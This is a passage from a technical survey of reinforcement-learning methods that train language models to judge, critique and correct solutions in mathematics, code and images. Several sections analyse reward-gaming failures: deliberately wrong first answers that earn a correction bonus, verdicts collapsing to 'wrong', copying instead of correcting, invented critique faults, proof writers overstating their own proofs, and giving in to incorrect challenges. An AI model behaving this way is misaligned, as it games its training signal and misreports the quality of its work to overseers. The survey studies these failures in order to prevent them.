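The alternating schedule beat solve-only RL at every size, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. Training on verdicts first and then on solving was less useful. At 1.5B and 3B, it scored slightly lower than training on verdicts alone, so replacing the last 600 verdict steps with solving practice brought no visible benefit.

The 7B model scored 1.7 points lower on average after mixed training than after solve-only RL. This is weak evidence that the two objectives interfere, because the loss came from two small contests. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and by 8.3 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed model averaged 38.6% and the solve-only model 37.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found a small average gain from mixed training in a different 7B model. Even so, mixing may well be a worse schedule than alternating.

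### Critique-Coder

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested mixed training on programming. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which already wrote long reasoning, on about 23,000 coding problems. For 20% of the problems, the prompt showed a program and asked for a critique ending in a verdict of true or false. The rest were solve prompts, with a reward equal to the share of tests the program passed. The solve-only model trained on the same problems, so each critique prompt replaced a solve prompt.

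The programs shown to the models came from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model that doesn't write long reasoning. It solved 32.2% of the problems on the first attempt, while the 4B model solved 43.7%. The team points out that its models therefore weren't learning from a stronger teacher.

A program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. The team chose this lenient threshold because some correct programs run slowly and time out. But most problems had up to 30 tests, so a program could fail 5 of 30 and still count as correct. If those failures came from a real bug, such as mishandling an empty list, a model that found the bug and rejected the program would get no reward. The labels are therefore least reliable for nearly correct programs, which need the most careful checking.

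The team trained the 4B model with several proportions of critique prompts, keeping the total number of prompts fixed. It chose the best training checkpoint by its score on LiveCodeBench, which is also one of the benchmarks in the reported average. This inflates the LiveCodeBench scores, so the last column below excludes them.

| 4B model | Average of five scores | Without LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
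| Before RL | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| 0% critiques (solve-only RL) | 45.7 | 43.0 |
| 20% critiques | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| 50% critiques | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| 100% critiques | 44.5 | 41.4 |

The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the benefit of the 20% mix. Without LiveCodeBench, the mix's lead over solve-only RL shrinks only from 1.5 to 1.2 points. For the 8B model, the lead is 1.7 points with LiveCodeBench and 1.9 without it.

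Training on critiques alone left the model slightly worse overall than before RL. Ruan and colleagues suggest that such a model leans towards evaluating programs and gets worse at writing complete ones. That is plausible, though much of the decline comes from BigCodeBench-Hard, where the score fell from 20.9% to 17.6%, or about five of 148 problems. On LiveCodeBench, the critique-only model improved from 54.2% before RL to 56.6%, the same score as the solve-only model. Critiques alone seem not to have helped this model overall, and may have harmed it.

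The gains also extended beyond programming. On four logic tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the 4B model averaged 46.7% before RL, 48.8% after solve-only RL and 52.8% after RL with 20% critiques. The critique-trained model beat the solve-only model on all four tasks, by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Its overall lead amounts to about 28 of 720 questions, which is encouraging but not decisive. It is also odd that critiquing programs would help with logic puzzles when the model couldn't use its own verdicts to choose among its finished programs, as a later section describes.

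### Learning to judge by imitation

The idea that judging helps solving predates most of these RL experiments. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models to reproduce critiques that GPT-4o had written of other models' unreliable answers. These models scored 4–10% higher on six mathematics benchmarks than models trained to imitate correct solutions, and matched a replication of DeepSeek-R1 that had used 140 times as much compute. However, GPT-4o's critiques contain its own reasoning about each problem, so the models may have learned mathematics from a stronger model rather than benefited from practice at judging.

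*VeriThinker* mostly avoids this problem because its training answers contain no reasoning. Chen, Ma and colleagues collected about 340,000 solutions and taught models to respond to each with one of two fixed sentences, stating either that every step is correct or that there may be mistakes. Three Qwen2.5 models that normally write short solutions improved by 1.6 to 3.2 points on MATH500 and by 0.5 to 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

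The team also trained three models that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy over MATH500 and two years of AIME rose by 1.7, 3.1 and 0.4 points, while their reasoning became 24% to 34% shorter. The team suggests that a reasoning model implicitly judges each step as it goes. If it judges the step correct, it moves on, and if not, it checks again, so more accurate judgments should lead to fewer needless checks.

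To test this, the team took correct solutions to 50 problems, cut each off just before the first "Wait", and measured how likely each model was to write "Wait" next. The 7B model was much less likely to write it after verdict training. When the team inserted an error before the cut, the trained model was about 1% more likely to write "Wait" than the original. A model trained to imitate short solutions became less likely to write it with or without the error.

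The drop on correct text is partly a result of the test's design. The team cut the solutions at places where the original model had written "Wait", so the model probably gave that word an unusually high probability there, and almost any retraining would lower it. Comparing correct and faulty text is more informative because both versions are cut at the same places. The comparison suggests that verdict training made the model more selective about when to check, although the probability of one word doesn't show whether the check would have found the error.

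### Judging answers about images

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. Each of the 40,000 training prompts contained an image, a question and two answers from other models. The model had to choose the better answer or declare a tie. Matching the choice supplied by people or a GPT model counted for 90% of the reward, and putting the reasoning and the choice in the required format made up the other 10%. The model never received a reward for answering a question itself.

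After training on verdicts, the model's average over 24 benchmarks rose from 54.3 to 57.4. The paper calls this a 5.7% gain, which is relative. Two of the benchmarks test judging, so the other 22 measure solving better. Given the same instruction to reason first, the untrained model averages 53.7 on those 22, the model trained on verdicts averages 56.4, and a model trained on 70,000 problem-solving prompts averages 56.7. Training on judging improved solving almost as much as training on solving did, and it used fewer prompts.

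Wang, Li and colleagues also ran a control that few other teams have run. They trained on the same 40,000 prompts but rewarded only the format, and the model averaged only 54.0 over the 22 benchmarks. By this comparison, most of the gain comes from the preference reward. However, GRPO provides no further learning signal once the model follows the format every time, so the control may have had much less effective training than its number of steps suggests.

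The pattern of the gains supports the first premise of the argument for transfer. The average score on benchmarks of visual perception and general questions about images was 57.4 before training, 57.4 after format training, and 60.7 after verdict training. To choose between two descriptions of a picture, a model has to identify which details are in the picture, and the same skill helps it answer questions about other pictures.

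Fine-tuning the model to imitate GPT-written reasons for the same 40,000 choices instead lowered its average over all 24 benchmarks slightly, to 53.6. *Critique Fine-Tuning* found the opposite in mathematics. One possible reason is that a written critique of a mathematical solution teaches mathematics, while a written critique of an image description may teach little about how to see.

The team also tried combining verdict and solve prompts. On the 22 benchmarks, training on a mix of the two scored 55.5, training on verdicts and then solving scored 56.5, and training on solving and then verdicts scored 57.5. The mixed model did worse than models trained on either kind of prompt alone, although it had the data from both.

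### Why the results for verdicts alone disagree

Duo and colleagues ran the largest test of verification-only training in mathematics. Their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had already learned long reasoning by imitation. For each training problem, they collected 8 solutions from this model and 8 from another model, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The model judged only the final write-up of each solution, without the chain of thought. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they report the model's score before RL.

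The table compares the five experiments, each with its own benchmarks, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Solutions to judge | Before RL | Solve-only RL | Verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 7B | Stored, balanced | 41.6 | 56.7 | 48.3 |
| Duo and colleagues, 30B | Stored, balanced within each problem | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, 7B | Stored pairs from other models | 53.7 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
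| Ruan and colleagues, 4B | Stored, from another model | 44.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B | Fresh, balanced within each batch | Not given | 38.9 | 38.4 |

In GC-RL, verdict training fell far short of solve-only RL even when Yang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models. It improved Llama 3.1 8B by 5.1 points and Mistral 7B by 5.8, while solve-only RL improved them by 15.5 and 23.6. They found the same gap with a base model that they had fine-tuned only on critiques. The starting model might explain part of the gap in that case, because such a model has much to learn about writing complete solutions in the right format, and verdict prompts give it no practice at that.

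Whether the solutions are fresh or stored doesn't explain why some experiments succeeded and others failed either. Verification-only training on fresh solutions collapsed for Yang and colleagues but not for Chen and colleagues, probably because Chen's team filtered and balanced each batch.

Filtering might also explain the poor result in *Critique-Coder*. Ruan and colleagues do not say that they balanced right and wrong programs, and the model that wrote the programs failed about two thirds of the problems on its first attempt. The lenient threshold would have relabelled some of those failures as correct, but a model that rejected every program could still have been right more than half the time. However, GC-RL's stored solutions were balanced, and its verdict-only models still lagged far behind.

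The size of the gain from solve-only RL fits the results better. In the three experiments where solve-only RL improved the model by 3 points or less, verdict training came within about a point of solve-only RL. In GC-RL, where solve-only RL gained 15 to 27 points across the five models, verdict training achieved only 25% to 44% of that gain. Verdict training may therefore look comparable to solve-only RL mainly where the model has little left to gain from solving practice, or where the solve-only run went badly. The starting scores for Chen and colleagues' 7B model suggest their result is one of these cases.

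Verdict training still improved solving in GC-RL at every model size, as well as in *JudgeRLVR* and *LLaVA-Critic-R1*. In *JudgeRLVR*, training on verdicts and then on solving worked better than either alone. A model trained for 145 steps on verdicts and then 105 on solving averaged 79.8% on mathematics, compared with 76.1% after 250 steps of solving alone. The largest gain was on HMMT, a university-run contest for school students, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 70.0%.

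The order mattered little for mathematics. When Duo and colleagues replaced the verdict stage with an even mix of verdict and solve prompts, the final average was 79.7%. Outside mathematics, on science, coding, logic, general knowledge and instruction-following, the mix scored 75.0%, against 78.1% for verdicts first. Verdicts alone scored 77.8%, while solve-only RL lowered the starting score from 74.5% to 73.7%. So nearly all of the improvement outside mathematics came from the verdict stage.

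### Whether any second task would do

Practice at judging might help just because it differs from solving. Solve-only RL repeats one kind of prompt thousands of times, which can make a model too specialized, and almost any other task might counteract this. Two results fit that explanation. In *Critique-Coder*, training on a mix of solving and judging beat training on either alone, and in both *Critique-Coder* and *JudgeRLVR*, verdict training helped on subjects not in the training data.

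Chen, Ma and colleagues tested whether the verdict labels need to be right by training on five versions of their data, all with the same prompts. One had the original sentences, one swapped them so that right solutions got the negative sentence, one used "Yes" and "No", one used "North" and "South", and one assigned the responses at random. The first four all shortened the model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy, but random labels didn't shorten it. The labels therefore had to separate right solutions from wrong ones, though their wording didn't matter, which suggests that variety isn't the whole explanation. But this experiment used imitation, and its clearest result was about the length of the reasoning, not accuracy.

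The format-only control in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* supports the same conclusion for RL, though its reward may have saturated early. Task variety also can't easily explain the gains from training on verdicts alone, because those models practised only one task during RL. If adding any second task helped, mixing tasks should help reliably, but the mixed model in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* did worse than both single-task models.

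The case is weaker for the gains of one or two points that come from adding verdicts to solving. None of these experiments compares verdict prompts with an equal number of prompts from an unrelated task, such as logic puzzles with known answers, or with verdict prompts that have random labels. Random labels would be a stronger control than a format reward, because verdicts in a group would still earn different rewards and the model would keep changing throughout training. If a 20% share of randomly labelled critiques improved *Critique-Coder* as much as correctly labelled ones did, little of its gain would come from learning to judge.

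## Training a model to correct a solution

In a correction task, the prompt shows a solution, often one the model has just written, and the model earns the reward if its new answer is right. This rewards better answers directly, whereas a verdict task rewards the model for judging a solution, and any improvement in its own answers is a side effect.

### Four transitions

When a model answers a problem twice, its answers can go from right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong. Suppose three models each answer 100 problems twice.

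| Model | First answers right | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Second answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Solves again | 60 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 60 |
| Repairs | 50 | 48 | 2 | 12 | 38 | 60 |

All three models end at 60% accuracy, so a reward for the second answer is the same on average for all three. The net change in accuracy from the first answer to the second is also zero for both the model that copies and the one that starts over. The second row assumes all problems are equally hard. With real problems, a model that starts over would change fewer answers, because it would tend to fail the same hard problems twice.

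### The collapse into copying

Much of the later work builds on experiments by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve MATH problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

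Imitation didn't teach models to correct their own solutions. One model learned from pairs of wrong and right solutions, mixed with pairs in which both were right. It scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answers changed between right and wrong. Training on stored first attempts also made the model better at correcting those attempts but worse at correcting its own.

RL on fresh solutions removes that mismatch, but the model still learned to copy its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. They explain that the model can earn the same reward on the training problems by improving between attempts or by giving its best answer first and leaving it alone.

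Their method, SCoRe, works against copying in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while a penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first attempt. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, the total is 3 for going from wrong to right, 2 for right to right, 0 for wrong to wrong, and −1 for right to wrong. The total equals (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so when α is above 1, as the team recommends, a right first answer lowers the total for a given second answer. If training credits the first attempt with this total, a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose and then fixing it. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the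 bonus.

| Training | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Solve-only RL | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |

The paper's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts before training, and rose by 4.4 points after it. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where the model fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to fix. A developer would probably care more that SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points more accurate than the solve-only model's first answers, though SCoRe has to write two solutions. On HumanEval, a coding test, the share of fixed answers rose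 from 7.9% to 15.2%, so there the model learned to do more than keep its first answers.

### Checking and retrying in one response

SCoRe needs a second prompt to start the correction. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead taught models to check and retry within a single response. After each attempt, the model writes "Wait, let me recheck my solution", followed by a short verification and a verdict. It stops if the verdict is "correct" and otherwise tries again. These are in-chain checks, although they follow a fixed format and cover whole answers, not single steps.

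Training began with imitation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team built 3,111 examples from MATH problems, each with up to three of the model's own wrong solutions followed by a correct one. They included more wrong solutions for harder problems. GPT-4 wrote the verifications, and the team discarded any with the wrong verdict. The model learned to reproduce the verifications and the final solution, but not the wrong solutions.

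The team compared two styles of verification. To check the answer 398 for 17 × 24, "problem-solving" verification multiplies the numbers again and compares the results. "Confirmative" verification tests the answer another way, for example by dividing 398 by 17, which gives about 23.4 instead of 24. Even when told not to solve the problem again, GPT-4o wrote confirmative verifications in only 44 of 100 cases. The table shows, in percent, how each style judged first answers on MATH500 after the supervised start.

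| Model | Problem-solving: catch rate | False-alarm rate | Confirmative: catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 12.7 | 78.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.4 | 9.8 | 70.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 56.7 | 8.8 | 68.0 | 17.2 |

Confirmative verification caught more errors but raised about twice as many false alarms. The gap between the error-detection and false-alarm rates was similar for both styles in two of the models and clearly smaller for confirmative verification in Qwen2, so the style mostly made the models stricter. The team chose it for the main experiments because its verdicts were less biased towards "correct".

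Training then continued with RL on about 10,000 problems, using one of two rewards. Outcome-level RL gives the whole response 1 if the last answer is right and −1 otherwise. This is solve-only RL applied to a model that already uses the checking format. Process-level RL gives each attempt and each verdict its own reward, 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 408, and the model answers 398, rejects it, answers 408 and accepts it. Outcome-level RL rewards the whole response, including the wrong attempt, while process-level RL gives the first attempt −1 and the other three parts 1 each.

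### What the supervised start and RL each added

The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for models that imitated an equal amount of long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model.

| Model | Before training | Supervised start | Then process-level RL | Then outcome-level RL | Imitating QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 39.5 |
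| Qwen2 7B | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 58.4 |

Initial supervised training raised the mathematics model's score by 23.7 points, and RL added at most 3.1 more. Seven AMC 2023 problems account for 2.5 of those 3.1 points. Training the model to imitate QwQ raised the score almost as much as the initial supervised training did, so most of the supervised gain probably had little to do with the checking format.

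The published transition rates support this. They correspond to whole numbers of problems out of the 500 in MATH500, so the counts for the mathematics model can be calculated from them.

| Training | First answers right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 408 | 6 | 8 |
| Then process-level RL | 410 | 11 | 6 |
| Then outcome-level RL | 412 | 12 | 4 |

These counts give final scores two problems below the reported ones, but the pattern is clear. After the initial supervised training, the model fixed 6 wrong answers and spoiled 8 correct ones, so correction did not contribute to its rise from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500. Outcome-level RL then improved the final score by 14 problems, 4 from better first answers and 10 from better correction, so it did teach this model to correct itself more usefully, though on a small scale.

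Ma and colleagues also measured the verdicts inside the responses. They report verdict accuracy V, the catch rate c (which they call error recall), and precision s, the share of accepted answers that are right. The share of attempts that are wrong is then

w = V(1 − s) / (s(1 − c) + c(1 − s))

and the false-alarm rate is 1 − (V − wc)/(1 − w). The last column below is a new calculation from these formulas.

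| Model and training | Verdict accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, supervised start | 61.6 | 66.8 | 40 |
| Then process-level RL | 74.6 | 64.8 | 23 |
| Then outcome-level RL | 66.5 | 70.1 | 35 |
| Qwen2, supervised start | 58.3 | 81.9 | 65 |
| Then process-level RL | 67.9 | 86.7 | 55 |
| Then outcome-level RL | 63.9 | 87.3 | 64 |

The false-alarm rates are much higher than for first answers alone. One likely reason is that a model rejects a right answer, tries again, writes the same answer and rejects it again, so a single response can add several false alarms. This would also explain why so few right answers ended up wrong.

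Rewarding verdicts directly helped mainly by reducing false alarms. In the mathematics model, process-level RL nearly halved them, while the catch rate fell by two points. Even so, accepting every attempt would have given more accurate verdicts (about 81%), because most attempts were correct. Outcome-level RL, which did not reward verdicts, slightly improved both rates.

The improvement in catching errors didn't carry over to other subjects. After outcome-level RL, the share of errors the model caught fell from 75.2% to 72.2% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts, and from 32.4% to 29.0% on FOLIO, a logic test. The accuracy of its verdicts still rose by about three percentage points on both, so the model had become better at accepting right answers.

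### Revising only after a "wrong" verdict

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) skips the supervised start and begins RL from ordinary instruction-tuned models. The model answers, judges its answer in a second turn, and revises it only if the verdict is "wrong". Each answer and each verdict gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, and a revised answer also gets SCoRe's bonus.

PAG has the model revise an answer only when it has judged that answer wrong, which makes copying the first answer much less likely to be rewarded. PAG's 1.5B model got 62% of MATH500 right at the first attempt, so if it always had to answer twice, copying would earn the second reward 62% of the time. Based on its published error rates, only about 18% of the answers it rejected were right, so copying one of those would earn the reward only about 18% of the time. When the model had to revise every answer, it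 quickly stopped changing its answers.

The verdicts can collapse too. Suppose a verdict is credited with both its own reward and the reward for the answer that follows. If the first answer is right, "correct" earns 1 and ends the exchange. "Wrong" earns 0, but the model can then repeat its right answer and earn 1, so the totals are equal. If the first answer is wrong, "wrong" earns 1 and gives the model a chance to earn another 1 by correcting the answer. A model that always says "wrong" and repeats its right answers therefore earns as much as a perfect judge. PAG prevents this collapse by crediting each turn only with its own reward. Without this restriction, the model called every answer wrong.

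The table gives first and final accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 samples per problem. The Qwen2.5 7B scores are averages over four benchmarks, and the others are for MATH500.

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve-only RL | 61.6, then 62.4 | 32.4, then 32.4 | 34.7, then 35.5 |
| Two answers, no verdict | 62.1, then 64.0 | 33.3, then 35.4 | 35.8, then 36.9 |
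| SCoRe, re-implemented | 61.9, then 63.9 | 32.0, then 35.2 | 34.8, then 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2, then 65.2 | 35.1, then 36.7 | 36.3, then 38.3 |

PAG's final answers beat the next best method's by 0.9 to 1.3 points in all three cases. The plain two-answer method collapsed by the team's measure, but it still gained 1.1 to 2.1 points between attempts and did about as well as SCoRe on two of the models, so copying most answers does little harm if the few changes are good ones.

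PAG made a much larger difference to judging. On MATH500, the trained 1.5B and 7B models caught 65.8% and 76.4% of their own wrong answers and accepted 91.2% and 94.2% of their right ones. Their verdicts were 81.7% and 90.7% accurate, compared with about 62% and 80% if they had accepted every answer. The untrained 7B model caught only 14.3% of its wrong answers, but it also accepted only 57.8% of its right ones. It probably often failed to give a readable verdict, so part of the improvement probably came from learning the verdict format.

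After this training, the model was better at spotting wrong answers than at correcting them. Out of 100 MATH500 problems, the 7B model rejected about 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones, yet its accuracy rose by only 2 points. It must have corrected between 2 and 7 of the 15, depending on how many of the right answers it changed to wrong ones. This is to be expected, since a model that has just failed a problem is likely to fail it again.

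### Keeping a right answer under criticism

A model that revises its work also has to resist bad criticism. In Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, the model answers a science question and then receives feedback that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses approval. The feedback never reveals the right answer, and its tone is random, so the model can't learn simply to change whatever someone criticizes. The reward depends on the transition:

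| Transition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1.0 |
| Right to right | 0.6 |
| Wrong to wrong | −0.1 |
| Right to wrong | −1.0 |

The team trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The next table shows the 9B model's results as components are added one at a time, in percentages of all questions.

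| Version | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Reward for transitions | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
| Adjusted reward sizes | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| Separate model picks the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

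With a reward for the final answer alone, the model fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Rewarding transitions doubled the fixes without increasing the number of right answers lost. The last row shouldn't count as evidence of better self-correction, because a second model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers and reasons about them before choosing. The second model raised accuracy by 2.6 points but nearly tripled the number of right answers lost. Without it, the gain over the untrained model is 7.6 points instead of 10.2.

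The penalty for failing to correct a wrong answer also needs careful tuning. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 led the model to fix more wrong answers, but at 0.4 it fixed fewer and abandoned more correct ones.

Comparing these rewards within a group can penalize a response for keeping a right answer. Suppose the model answers a question four times, twice correctly, and all four second answers are right. The two responses that kept a right answer earn 0.6 and the two that corrected a wrong one earn 1, so the first two get an advantage of −1. A reward based only on the final answer would give all four an advantage of zero. Part of the wider spread of rewards comes from the first answer, which the second response can't change, though Xu and colleagues see the spread as a richer signal. Process-level RL in S2R avoids the problem by comparing attempts and verdicts only when they share the same history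 of earlier successes and failures.

ReCrit's feedback contains no argument. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested models against challengers that argued for a different answer. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, they ended on the right answer 84.1% and 93.2% of the time, respectively. These models mostly gave in, whether or not the challenger was right. Training them with SCoRe improved their answers but hardly changed how often they gave up right ones. SCoRe's low rate of changing right answers to wrong ones on MATH may therefore not carry over to settings where a challenger argues against the model.

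Abbasloo and Cheng's method has the model argue against its answer, judge whether that argument is valid, and then answer again. The model receives 0.4 for a correct judgment, on top of rewards for both answers. It loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer or rejecting a valid argument. On average, models trained this way abandoned right answers 25 and 36 percentage points less often than conventionally trained ones.

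### Whether a model has to read the solution

None of the rewards for the second answer requires the model to read the first. The first answer's reward, r₁, is fixed by the time the model writes its second, so SCoRe's bonus only multiplies the benefit of a correct second answer by 1 + α. In ReCrit, a correct second answer earns 1.6 more than a wrong one if the first answer was correct, and 1.1 more if the first was wrong. A model that ignores the first solution and solves the problem correctly gets the full benefit either way.

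Some methods openly ask for a fresh attempt. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), which involves no training, shows an uncertain model its previous answer and tells it to discard that answer and start from first principles. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) feeds the first response back for correction and trains mainly on cases that end in a right answer, which the model can reach either by copying a correct first response or by starting over. *ScRPO* (2025) is meant to reward diagnosing the error. It tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong and applies the training update only to the self-correction text. But that text can contain a new solution instead of a diagnosis, and because the earlier answer is always wrong, the model never has to decide whether to keep it.

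Rewarding the model's verdict, as PAG and S2R's process-level RL do, requires slightly more of the model, because it must read at least the last line of the solution to check the answer. It can still do this by solving the problem again and comparing the two answers. S2R's confirmative style avoids solving the problem again, but the model can still use only the final answer. None of these designs rewards the model for finding the incorrect step.

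A model may still learn to use the earlier work because that is easier than starting over. Kumar and colleagues found that with 32 solutions per problem, majority voting over independent solutions added 7.4 points. When half of the 32 were corrections, the gain rose to 10.5 points. The corrections helped more than extra first attempts, but SCoRe's training favors second answers, so they might have been better even if the model couldn't see the first solution.

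A cleaner test would give the model the same problem once with a correct solution, once with a wrong one and once with an unrelated one, then compare its second answers. If accuracy were the same in all three cases, the model would not be using the solution it was shown. None of these papers reports this test, but Abbasloo and Cheng come closest. They removed the content of the opposing argument along with the part of the reward that depended on it, and the improvement shrank by half to two thirds.

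## Rewarding the reasons given for a verdict

Suppose a model reads the solution to 17 × 24 that ends in 398 and writes, "Step 1 is wrong, because 17 × 20 is 350, so the solution is incorrect." The verdict is right, but the reason is made up, since 17 × 20 is 340 and the error is in step 2. Another critique points out that 17 × 4 is 68 and also ends in "incorrect". A reward based only on the verdict gives both critiques the same score, so training makes both more probable.

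Balancing right and wrong solutions removes the advantage of blind guessing, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing reasons. A model may correctly judge an answer wrong, perhaps because it looks too small, and then make up where the error occurred. Its verdicts are reliably rewarded, so training reinforces the made-up reasons too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes critics that reject correct programs after tracing the code wrongly. A verdict reward would penalize those critics, but it would fully reward them if the same careless tracing led them to reject a broken program.

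### Marking the critique itself

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs. Proofs often have no final answer for a program to check, so they needed verdicts backed by sound reasons. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete, rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

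The team then used GRPO to train a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score s′. With s as the expert's score, the verifier's reward was

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

and R_format is 1 for an analysis in the required form and 0 otherwise. This reward is generous to cautious scores. A verifier that always answers 0.5 earns at least 0.5 on every proof, and no other constant score does better unless more than half of the proofs deserve a 0 or more than half deserve a 1.

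The formula also gives full marks to a correct score backed by invented faults, which the team calls a critical vulnerability. To close it, experts marked the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. The meta-verifier gives 0 if every reported fault is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all the faults are real, or the analysis reports none, it gives 1, with a deduction to 0.5 for inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit the reported faults. The verifier's reward became

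R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

A proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even might start with the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and end with their sum, 2a + 2b + 2, leaving out the step that this is twice a + b + 1. The experts might give it 0.5 because of the omission.

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
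| Names it and also invents an error in the addition | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only invents an error in the addition | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row has a full R_meta because the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only R_score penalizes a missed fault. A verifier that can't find a suspected gap in this proof therefore gets a higher reward for passing the proof than for inventing an objection, which could make the verifier more lenient.

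With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that had trained the verifier also gave these quality marks. The average includes analyses that report no faults, which get high marks almost automatically. If these made up half the total and all earned 1, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92, so invented faults may have been more common at the start than the 0.85 average suggests.

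A developer can rely less on a second judge by asking for reasons in a form that is easy to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a model to judge images, compared written explanations with boxes drawn around the faulty region. The boxes, combined with separate training objectives for the verdict and the reason, worked better. In arithmetic, the equivalent would be naming the first wrong step, which a program can compare with a label.

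### Paying a proof writer to admit its faults

Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. They noticed that when this writer had to produce a proof and assess it in one output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment too:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score × R_meta, as before, but applied to the writer's assessment of its own proof. The table shows the total when the verifier scores the proof correctly.

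| Proof deserves | Writer's assessment | For the proof | For the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Claims 0.5 and names the gap | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Claims 0 and names the fatal error | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Admitting the gap in the odd-numbers proof gives a reward 0.12 higher than hiding it, and repairing the gap adds another 0.38. Deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting its flaws is a poor strategy because the reward is only 0.24.

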